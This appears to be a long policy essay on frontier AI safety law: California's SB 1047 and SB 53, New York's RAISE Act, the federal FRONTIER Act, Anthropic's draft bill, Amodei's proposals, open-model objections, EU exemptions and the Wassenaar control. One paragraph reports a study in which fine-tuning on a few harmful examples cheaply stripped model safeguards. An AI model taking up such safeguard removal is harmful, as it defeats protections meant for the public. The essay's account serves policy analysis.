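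In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun, who directs Open Markets Institute Europe, argues that a safety rule that made open models harder to release or use would protect OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. The two companies are spending enormous sums while cheap open-weight models, many of them Chinese, follow a few months behind, and customers can switch easily. Von Thun fears that governments will let the two companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American companies are calling for slower development just as Chinese models undercut them on price. Von Thun and Loke also think that the companies' safety concerns are genuine.

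The usual reply is that frontier bills exempt small companies. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill would apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual research spending exceeds $1 billion. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the main House bill, similarly argues that it lets smaller innovators get on with building things.

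This reply works fairly well against the claim that frontier bills are barriers to entry. The House bill applies above 10^26 FLOP, and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 took roughly a seventeenth of that to train, so the rule would be a poor way to hobble Chinese open models. Chip export controls would suit that purpose much better because their burden falls on Chinese developers. OpenAI reportedly supports tightening them, and Amodei does too. Their support fits the general pattern that companies accept a restriction more readily when the burden falls on someone else, but it doesn't prove bad faith, since export controls also have a security rationale.

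The exemption for small companies doesn't prevent a different kind of capture, in which a company writes a weak rule that displaces stronger ones. Detecting this requires comparing the company's rule with whatever it would replace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) answers the charge of capture by pointing to Anthropic's record of advocating regulation even when doing so brought that accusation. This record is some evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't establish whether a particular bill is good.

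### From SB 1047 to the laws that passed

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was the strictest frontier bill that any American legislature has passed. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down completely and a yearly outside audit. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage.

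OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic offered to support it if Wiener amended it. The company objected mainly to the state's power to punish developers before any harm had occurred and to a new agency that would oversee the rules. In August 2024 Wiener dropped the agency and the criminal penalties for lying to it. He also limited the heaviest fines to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat, and required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it.

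Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 despite the concessions. His stated reason differed from the companies' main complaints. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, so it could burden harmless uses of a large model while missing a smaller one used in a dangerous setting. Some prominent academics had also campaigned against the bill. Newsom may have had the industry in mind as well, but his veto message alone is not enough to tell.

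Wiener then introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It kept the 10^26 threshold and applied most duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. SB 53 dropped the audits and the power to hold back a dangerous release. Anthropic, which had not endorsed the vetoed bill, endorsed SB 53.

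New York went through the same process in a single bill. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition, cut the maximum fines by 90%, and brought the bill close to California's law. The final law kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's and created a state office to oversee developers.

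| Bill | Who it covers | Main duties | Who can stop a model | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed, 2024 (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly audit, incident reports within 72 hours | The developer must withhold an unreasonably risky model; the state can go to court | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% |
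| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Developers of frontier models that have spent over $100 million on compute | Safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | The developer must withhold an unreasonably risky model | $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties on those earning over $500 million | Published framework, model reports, incident reports usually within 15 days | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
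| RAISE Act as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a model that cost $1 billion in compute, SB 1047 allowed a fine of $100 million for a first serious violation. SB 53 allows only $1 million, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns in less than a day.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Amodei describes it and the other two as transparency laws that Anthropic helped pass. He explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Transparency was meant to provide evidence for better rules later.

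By 2025 the leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks and model reports voluntarily, so the new laws required little more of them. Such laws can still do some good by stopping a company from quietly abandoning the practice. How much good depends on the quality of what companies file, and Mowshowitz is sceptical. He notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to satisfy SB 53 that is separate from the policy it actually follows, and he thinks companies that cared less could easily game the reports.

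### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in Congress started out milder than SB 1047 in some ways and stricter in others. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes its frontier provisions as transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification, plus a three-year preemption clause.

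The three-year preemption clause drew immediate opposition. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter warning that technology companies would use the clause to get state laws struck down in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One signer, the Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, later told the Washington panel, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

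The frontier provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill would require model reports, risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers.

The bill would also restore the power to stop a model, which was dropped from the California and New York laws. A cabinet secretary could order restrictions on a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could then demand a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could go to a federal court in Washington after that. A summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

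In return, companies would get uniformity, because Section 9(b) would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that states could still enforce their general laws, set terms for their own purchases, protect children and regulate those who deploy or use AI. But two of those three subjects, transparency and incident reporting, are the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

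A ceiling on state law is worth accepting only if the federal rule is better than what the states would have done while the ceiling lasts. In July it was plausible that the FRONTIER Act would meet that test, because it included audits and a power to stop models, and the existing laws in California and New York included neither. The risk was that Congress would pass the bill and then neglect it in later years, while the ceiling kept states from filling the gaps.

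On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. According to a Politico story that Lau and colleagues summarise, the revised bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by 29 November.

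This revision removes most of what companies were to receive. They would face audits, large fines and a federal power to block models, and California could still add more restrictions. Companies may not see any reason to support it, but Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, offered one at the Washington panel. He argued that Congress should match the strongest protections in any state. The federal law could then serve as a common standard, and courts could resolve any direct conflicts in the ordinary way. States would have less to add, so companies might get something close to a single rulebook, though a strict one. Someone would still have to decide which state laws were more protective.

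Trahan may think she needs the companies less than she did in July, because Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. But ending a Senate filibuster normally takes 60 votes, and neither majority is near the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. The bill therefore still needs Republican votes in the Senate and a Republican president's signature, and it may lose both if its floor loses Obernolte's support.

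### Anthropic's October draft

On 16 October, between the two versions of the FRONTIER Act, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The draft covers many of the same subjects as the FRONTIER Act, including review by outside evaluators, but would give the government much less power.

The largest difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary order a stop before the case is argued, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge first. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the judge would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft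 lacked a matching instruction to weigh the harm of not blocking it.

The evaluators are the other weak point. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, and that a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This seems right, because a developer choosing between two evaluators has little reason to hire the one more likely to find a problem. The draft would never let the department set standards that might correct for this.

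The draft is also weaker than what Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had asked for four months earlier, in June. He wanted evaluators to be either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration, which does not let aircraft makers' inspectors appoint themselves.

Some of the criticism of Anthropic's draft also applies to the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc notes that Anthropic's draft would bar every other agency or official from suspending a model, but the FRONTIER Act would likewise make its own procedure the only federal way to deal with an imminent catastrophe. The two bills also preempted most of the same state laws, at least until Trahan's revision. Anthropic's draft went further by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, which is why Calvin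 thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Hashim dislikes the draft but still prefers its provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote this draft to protect itself after the Trump administration targeted it. That would explain why the draft leaves a hostile official little power, but not why it would have evaluators certify themselves. The draft also weakens the government far more than a fear of arbitrary orders required. The FRONTIER Act already makes the secretary justify an order, gives the developer a route to court and sends every order to Congress. Anthropic could instead have asked for a stricter standard of proof or a shorter deadline for the hearing.

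After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

### Amodei's November outline

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They are far stricter than the October draft. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them.

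Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, as well as at release. This would close the gap in rules that apply only once a company offers a model to customers. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.

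The fourth principle, the waiting period, would bar a developer for 60 to 90 days from using a much more capable new model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The last principle would block the training or deployment of models whose capabilities passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute. The principle would avoid relying on compute thresholds, which go out of date, but it requires a way to measure both capability and safety. He leaves the capability thresholds for an agency to set.

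The effect of the waiting period depends on how fast the developer is moving. Suppose a company needs c days to build each new model with the help of the last one, and the wait lasts w days. If no useful work could happen during the wait, each cycle would grow from c to c + w:

longest possible slowdown = (c + w) ÷ c

| Days to build each model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
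| 180 | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 90 | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 30 | 1.5 times | 3 times | 4 times |

So the wait has little effect while progress is slow and much more if AI systems begin building their successors within weeks, which is sensible for a speed limit. But these figures are upper bounds, because staff and older models could keep working during the wait. The limit also restricts the number of steps in a year but not their size. The exemption for safety work could be broad, since research that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too.

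Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, thinks the proposed waits are too short and that nothing in the outline would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Common Dreams also quotes Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who argue that nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be. They think case-by-case approval would therefore let companies continue as before with official endorsement. If they are right, the outline's blocking power could be worse than useless, because it would reassure people without protecting them. But a regulator that could not predict every danger might still catch some obvious ones.

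Mowshowitz welcomes the outline's support for a federal floor but is worried because he sees no explanation of how the tests and audits would be enforced. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised evaluators employee-like access, but he reports that they are giving less, partly to protect trade secrets.

Without waiting for Congress, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security. Amodei calls these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. Investors did not seem alarmed. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the news, though one morning's rise could have had many other causes.

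### A ban and a voluntary accord

Two other federal initiatives lie at opposite ends of the trade-off. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Common Dreams quotes Sanders comparing AI development to driving towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough.

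Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that a pause would deprive people of large benefits, and that companies can build advanced AI safely. Only the first argument concerns whether a pause would work, and Mowshowitz observes that it would be much weaker if China also paused. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. The answer would show whether Anthropic objects to any restriction or only to those that don't also apply to others.

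The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, had the companies' consent from the start. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that broke these commitments would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's disapproval.

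| Proposal | Who it covers | Main duties | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, in tiers by size | Model reports, risk plans, audits, incident reports | A cabinet secretary, with a hearing and court review afterwards |
| Anthropic's October draft | The largest developers | Tests, safety plans, outside reviews, incident reports | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
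| Amodei's November outline | Frontier companies | Risk assessments, licensed testing, embedded evaluators, waiting period, safety thresholds | Regulators, including during training and internal use |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Developers of advanced AI | A pause until federal rules exist; no superintelligence ever | The law itself forbids it |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | Nobody outside the company |

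### How much of this was the companies' doing

The state laws and the accord fit a simple account in which companies accept disclosure duties but resist giving anyone else the power to overrule them. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would both have banned releasing dangerous models, but neither ban became law. The October draft also fits, since it kept the disclosure duties but made the blocking power very hard to use.

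But a cautious governor could have produced the same state laws without any lobbying, and companies have failed several times to get what they wanted. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, even though the technology industry badly wanted preemption. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026 over CCIA's opposition, and Governor Ned Lamont signed it despite the group's request for a veto, according to Broadband Breakfast.

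Opponents had more success when the White House was among them. Fiefia's Utah bill, HB 286, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, which is little more than California already requires. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast. xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act in court. The legislature replaced the act before any judge had ruled, and EPIC complained that the new version dropped many of the safety and testing requirements.

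Three states are too few to establish a rule, and the companies may have influenced the White House's position. Von Thun thinks that under Trump economic power has turned into political influence. Companies have been willing to pay for influence. Leading the Future, a political fund, has more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the Assembly. But the industry does not have one position on these bills, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

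Some company influence also doesn't appear in spending or public statements. A sponsor who expects companies to fight an audit requirement may leave it out of the first draft, so no company needs to object. The public record would then show a mild bill and make the industry look cooperative.

The federal sequence is harder still to interpret, because so much else happened at the same time. Obernolte and Trahan had released their draft before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the breach can't explain why they began, though their co-sponsor Erin Houchin used it to argue for the bill on the day they introduced it. A backlash from safety advocates and a Democratic landslide came between Anthropic's weak draft in October and Amodei's strict outline in November. Any of these events might have changed the company's mind, or they might have changed its estimate of what Congress would do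 anyway, since a company that expects a strict law has good reason to propose one it can tolerate first.

Bullock doubts that Anthropic has changed. He says the October draft is the only federal bill the company has backed, and that it contained almost none of what Amodei now recommends. He overlooks, or discounts, Anthropic's support for the state transparency laws, but those laws put little burden on the company. He proposes that someone write the bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act may be close enough to serve as that bill, since it would leave stricter state laws in force and require audits of recursive self-improvement. Amodei has promised to make getting his principles passed into law one of his top priorities.

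## What researchers and open-model developers object to

SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, far more than a university laboratory can spend. Many academics campaigned against it anyway, because their work depends on models that richer organisations train and release.

A researcher who has a model's weights can examine its internal workings, retrain it, and repeat another group's experiment on the same model. A researcher with only API access cannot do most of this, and the company can change or withdraw the model before anyone checks a published result. In *Open Letter*, Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that it would stifle open-source development. Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, added that AI research, including safety research, needs open models. The R Street Institute, a think tank,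 published a more careful version of this objection in a coalition letter. Its signatories accepted that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but expected it to gradually phase out open models near the frontier.

CalChamber (2024), a business lobby that also opposed the bill, quotes another statement, signed by researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California. They feared that developers would release fewer open models, and they called AI risk forecasting and capability assessment unscientific. The second complaint applies to closed models too, since a rule based on a bad measurement is arbitrary whichever models it covers. That complaint is weaker now than in 2024. AISI's hacking tests, for example, measure a specific dangerous skill, though they don't measure how likely a catastrophe is.

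Some signatories of the veto letter feared that the bill would leave a few companies with closed models in control of AI. Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, argued that the bill would do most harm to universities, public bodies and small companies, which already lag behind the technology giants. Li also expected programmers to avoid building on a model that its developer might have to shut down. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that she was reportedly starting an AI company herself, and that amendments had limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer". The amendments resolve much of her concern about shutdowns, because developers do not control downloaded copies.

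Liability for misuse was harder to settle. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which all support open models, compared a model to a word processor, whose maker can't guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They added that developers could control what users do only by seriously harming rights such as privacy. A developer that has released its weights has even less control, because it can't see what people do with them.

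### The academic case for the bill

Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues (2024) gave a good answer to the ransom note objection in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*. They replied that a developer would be liable only in extreme cases, where the bill covered its model, the model caused or materially enabled one of the bill's critical harms in a way that a search engine or weaker model could not, and the developer had failed to take reasonable care.

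They also argued that liability could stop a release only if the developer itself thought the risk of catastrophe was too high, but fear of lawsuits might also lead a developer to withhold a model whose benefits to other people far exceeded its risks. A developer that gives a model away receives little of the benefit but pays the full cost of any lawsuit, including one it deserves to win.

Their reply to people who would regulate only the uses of AI is more convincing. If a criminal downloads a model and causes a disaster with it, the law can punish the criminal, but there was no business responsible for an "application" that a regulator could have inspected beforehand. And once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can take them back.

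These letters do not show what most academics thought. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed in favour of the bill, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, signed against it. Founders, investors and company engineers make up a large share of the veto letter's 228 signatories, whereas most of the other letter's signatories are professors and doctoral students.

### Whether restrictions push the danger elsewhere

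Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, objects on behalf of countries that cannot train their own models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the graphics chips that AI needs. The others can download an open model and adapt it, or send their data to a foreign company. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects that restrictions without a good alternative will push users towards unapproved tools and suppliers outside Western rules, where regulators see less.

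His evidence comes mostly from restrictions of other kinds. Smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in violation of American export controls, and 69% of organisations in one survey suspected or knew that their staff used prohibited AI tools. People could plausibly evade limits on model weights too, but these cases don't show how many would. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities.

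He also argues that restricting weights doesn't address the main weakness, fine-tuning. In a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples compromised a model's safeguards. This worked on the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, for less than $0.20, as well as on the open Llama 2, so closed models are not automatically safe. But a company that sells fine-tuning can screen the examples, test the result and close the customer's account, none of which the developer of a downloaded model can do.

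Gomes would rather build controls into the chips. These would log large training runs and prevent unauthorised copying of the most capable models by tying them to approved hardware. Ansari estimates that such chips are at least five and a half years from wide use. Open-model developers may not like these controls much better than the restrictions they would replace, since an open model is one that people can copy freely.

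### What the usual concessions give up

Legislators mostly respond to these objections by adding exemptions. SB 1047's sponsor amended the bill so that anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would not take on its developer's duties. This protected almost every academic, but it also exempted people who cheaply strip a model's safeguards, so the original developer had to remain responsible for their versions.

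The floor therefore did little for the companies that release the models academics depend on. Siddhartha Jain, an Nvidia scientist who signed the veto letter, predicted that large organisations would find releasing weights far too risky. If he was right, the exemption for adapting models would have been of little use to academics, because those organisations would have stopped releasing models to adapt.

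Public computing is a concession that sacrifices less safety. California lawmakers included CalCompute, a public computing cluster, in both SB 1047 and SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis says the cluster would support AI research and safety testing. It doesn't relieve anyone of a duty, but it also doesn't give academics the weights of closed models.

Lawmakers can also make a rule voluntary. Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reports that some opponents of SB 1047 supported SB 813, a later California bill for voluntary AI testing. Fathom, a safety nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 813, collected scholars' signatures in support of the bill in its *Open Letter*. But because the tests would be voluntary, a developer that expected to fail them could decline to take them.

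Vetted access keeps a restriction in place but exempts approved researchers. Giving these researchers the weights risks another leak like LLaMA's. Giving them only API access avoids that risk but rules out much of the research that academics want to do.

Even evaluators who work with a company can lack the access they need. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for OpenAI, said it had less time with the o3 model than with earlier ones and too little access to data and the model's internal reasoning. It could not make a robust assessment, according to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*. Companies can also use their terms of service to ban or threaten independent researchers who find flaws. More than 350 people signed a 2024 letter asking for legal protection for independent testing.

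This poor record mostly shows that companies have given researchers too little access. Researchers could study the weights inside a secure facility, which would reduce the risk of leaks. But the company or government running it would still choose who got in, and might exclude its critics.

### Research and open source in the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Recital 25 of the Act explains this exemption by citing freedom of science. A university that trained a model for a study and then let a hospital use it for patients would presumably lose the exemption. The Act also exempts research, testing and development of commercial products before they reach the market.

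This second exclusion gives up more protection, because it applies to companies, and dangerous models can do harm before release. But a developer must still notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also counts some internal uses, such as in a process essential to a service for customers, as placing a model on the market. It is less clear whether this covers a company that uses an unreleased model only to speed up its own AI research, the use that worries Barnett.

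The open-source exemption for general-purpose models is narrower than its name suggests.

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for regulators | Exempt | Required |
| Documents for firms that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| EU representative, for foreign developers | Exempt | Required |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Required | Required |
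| Safety evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Not required | Required |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use. A developer that releases a model only for research as a precaution therefore loses an exemption it would have kept by releasing the model to everybody. The Commission does allow proportionate licence terms against uses that seriously threaten public safety, although criminals will ignore them.

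The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, either because they exceed the compute threshold or because the Commission decides that their capabilities match those of the most advanced models. A separate exemption covers open-source AI systems, meaning finished products rather than models. According to INNOQ's condensed version of the Act, this second exemption does not cover banned practices, high-risk uses or systems with transparency duties.

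The exemption for open models mostly removes paperwork, so it reduces protection only a little. Kimi K2.5 avoids the safety duties, unless the Commission designates it, because its training compute is below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A closed model trained with the same amount of compute would avoid them for the same reason.

The Act's rule on modified models is more dangerous. Someone who fine-tunes a model becomes responsible as its provider only if they use more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Fine-tuning needs far less than that, so people who use it to remove safeguards will almost never become responsible.

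Above the threshold, the law treats open and closed models alike, even where remedies work differently for the two. The Commission can make a provider recall a model from the market, but no provider can recall copies that people have downloaded. Open-source licences are also designed to be irrevocable, and GitHub and other companies have objected to a proposed change to California's AI Transparency Act because its licence-revocation provisions conflict with that design.

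Nobody seems to have measured how much harm open-source exemptions have caused. In July 2024 a US federal agency advised the government to monitor open weights but not yet restrict them. House Science Committee Democrats cited that advice in a letter opposing SB 1047. Open models have become much better at hacking since then.

### The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

Researchers have already forced governments to rewrite one restriction on dual-use software. The countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on which weapons and dual-use technologies need export controls, and each country then writes its own rules. In December 2013 the 41 members added to their control list tools connected with "intrusion software", which gets past a device's protections to take data or change how the device runs. France and Britain had proposed the control after campaigners raised concerns about repressive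 governments. WorldECR's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) reports that the control surprised the security industry.

The members wanted to catch commercial spyware such as FinFisher. They controlled the equipment and software for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, though not intrusion software itself. But security researchers also develop intrusion software, to prove that a flaw is real. Just Security warned that it would be hard to write rules that covered FinFisher without also covering vulnerability information or even automatic updaters.

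On 20 May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), the American export-control agency, published a draft rule to carry out the agreement. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exemptions. According to The Government Contractor, the agency said the controlled technology would include "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

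Researchers objected that the rule would obstruct ordinary defensive work. People who find a flaw often report it to an anonymous email address set up for this purpose, so they cannot know who will read it. SecurityWeek explained that the email could count as an export if the reader was a foreign national. A multinational might also have been unable to send details of an attack to its own foreign offices in time. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that Symantec, FireEye and other security companies thought the definition covered some of their protective products. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the agency that the rule would directly affect his research and that the agency's later clarifications had not fixed the vague wording.

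In *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), Privacy International disagreed, arguing that the controls left people free to research, develop and even sell exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). EFF (2015), a digital rights group, blamed much of the problem on the American draft, since Britain's version did not affect vulnerability reporting. The American drafting made things worse, but the security companies had also objected to the definition in the international agreement.

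The Commerce Department withdrew the draft, and in 2017 the United States asked the other members to revise the control. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, took part in the talks and described them in The Hill. In December the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and responses to security incidents. Virus Bulletin welcomed the change in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017).

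The new wording left defenders free to share the emails and incident reports they rely on. But it depends on the sender's purpose, and the same exploit can help a company repair a product or help a spy break into it. Selling exploits was still unrestricted if Privacy International had read the control correctly, and the rule still did not apply to sellers outside the member countries. The control did cover the equipment and software used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software. This may protect some people, because a government that cannot build such systems has to buy them.

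The fix took four years, and at the end of 2018 the United States still had no rule of its own in force. Even if compute requirements fell only threefold each year, a fixed compute threshold would be 81 times too high after four years.

### Limits on research that makes training cheaper

Security researchers fought a rule that would have made them apply for licences. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues goes further and would forbid some research altogether, including work that reduces the compute needed to train general-purpose AI. There is a strong reason for this ban, because each published improvement in training efficiency weakens the treaty's compute cap.

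Academics are likely to object most to limits on efficiency research, because people with few chips have the most reason to study how to do more with them. A cap on compute barely affects most academics, who can't afford enough compute to reach it. Efficiency research also cuts electricity use and makes it cheaper to train models for medicine or climate science, so a ban would sacrifice many legitimate benefits.

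Scher and colleagues would exempt narrow applications, but nobody can reliably tell in advance which ideas will stay narrow. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation, but it also made language models much cheaper to train. An exemption for translation research would have allowed that work.

No survey in these debates asked academics about such a ban. The University of California statement suggests they might oppose one, because its signatories opposed a bill that did not forbid any research. However, Russell and colleagues acknowledged that some future AI research may pose more risks than benefits, as scientists in other fields have sometimes concluded about their own work. Researchers who accept that they should sometimes hold back might still object to a government making that decision for them.

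Governments could restrict either publishing this research or doing it. Limits on publication are easier to enforce because papers are visible. But leading companies already keep many of their training methods secret, so they would lose little, and they could keep using what they discovered. Academics would lose the main way they share results and build careers. A ban on the research itself would restrict companies too, and academics might find it fairer, but enforcing it would require the interviews and whistleblowers that Scher and colleagues propose.

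Governments could instead restrict only experiments that use a lot of compute. This would spare most universities and still slow the largest advances, which usually need big experiments. But it would miss methods that researchers can discover on a few chips. Some of those methods would work well on small clusters, which are the hardest for a treaty to monitor.

Paying researchers to do other work would reduce some of the resistance. If the ban affected 20,000 people, the upper end of what its drafters expect, giving each $500,000 a year for safety research or narrow applications would cost $10 billion a year. Governments serious enough to halt frontier AI could afford that. Researchers who object to losing their freedom to choose and publish their work would probably still refuse.

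## Why stricter agreements attract fewer countries

A government can impose rules on companies and universities without their consent, but a treaty binds only the countries that join it. Members can also leave, as Canada left the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the United States left the Paris Agreement. Negotiators therefore have to weigh how many countries will join a treaty against its depth. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) measures depth by how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

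Economists developed the theory mainly for pollution, because every country benefits from cleaner air but would rather have others pay for it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) concluded that a treaty can achieve very little when many countries share the problem and no third party can enforce it.

### A treaty among ten countries

Restraint in AI resembles pollution control in that it protects people everywhere, while the country that holds back pays for it. Suppose that n identical countries each choose an effort q. Every country gains b from each unit of total effort Q, no matter who makes it, and pays cq²/2 for its own:

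payoff = bQ − cq²/2

A country acting alone raises its effort until one more unit would cost as much as it gains, which happens at b/c. If k countries sign a treaty and choose the effort that is best for them as a group, they count the benefit to all k members, so each makes an effort of kb/c. Outsiders still make an effort of b/c. Together they make:

total effort = (k² + n − k) × b/c

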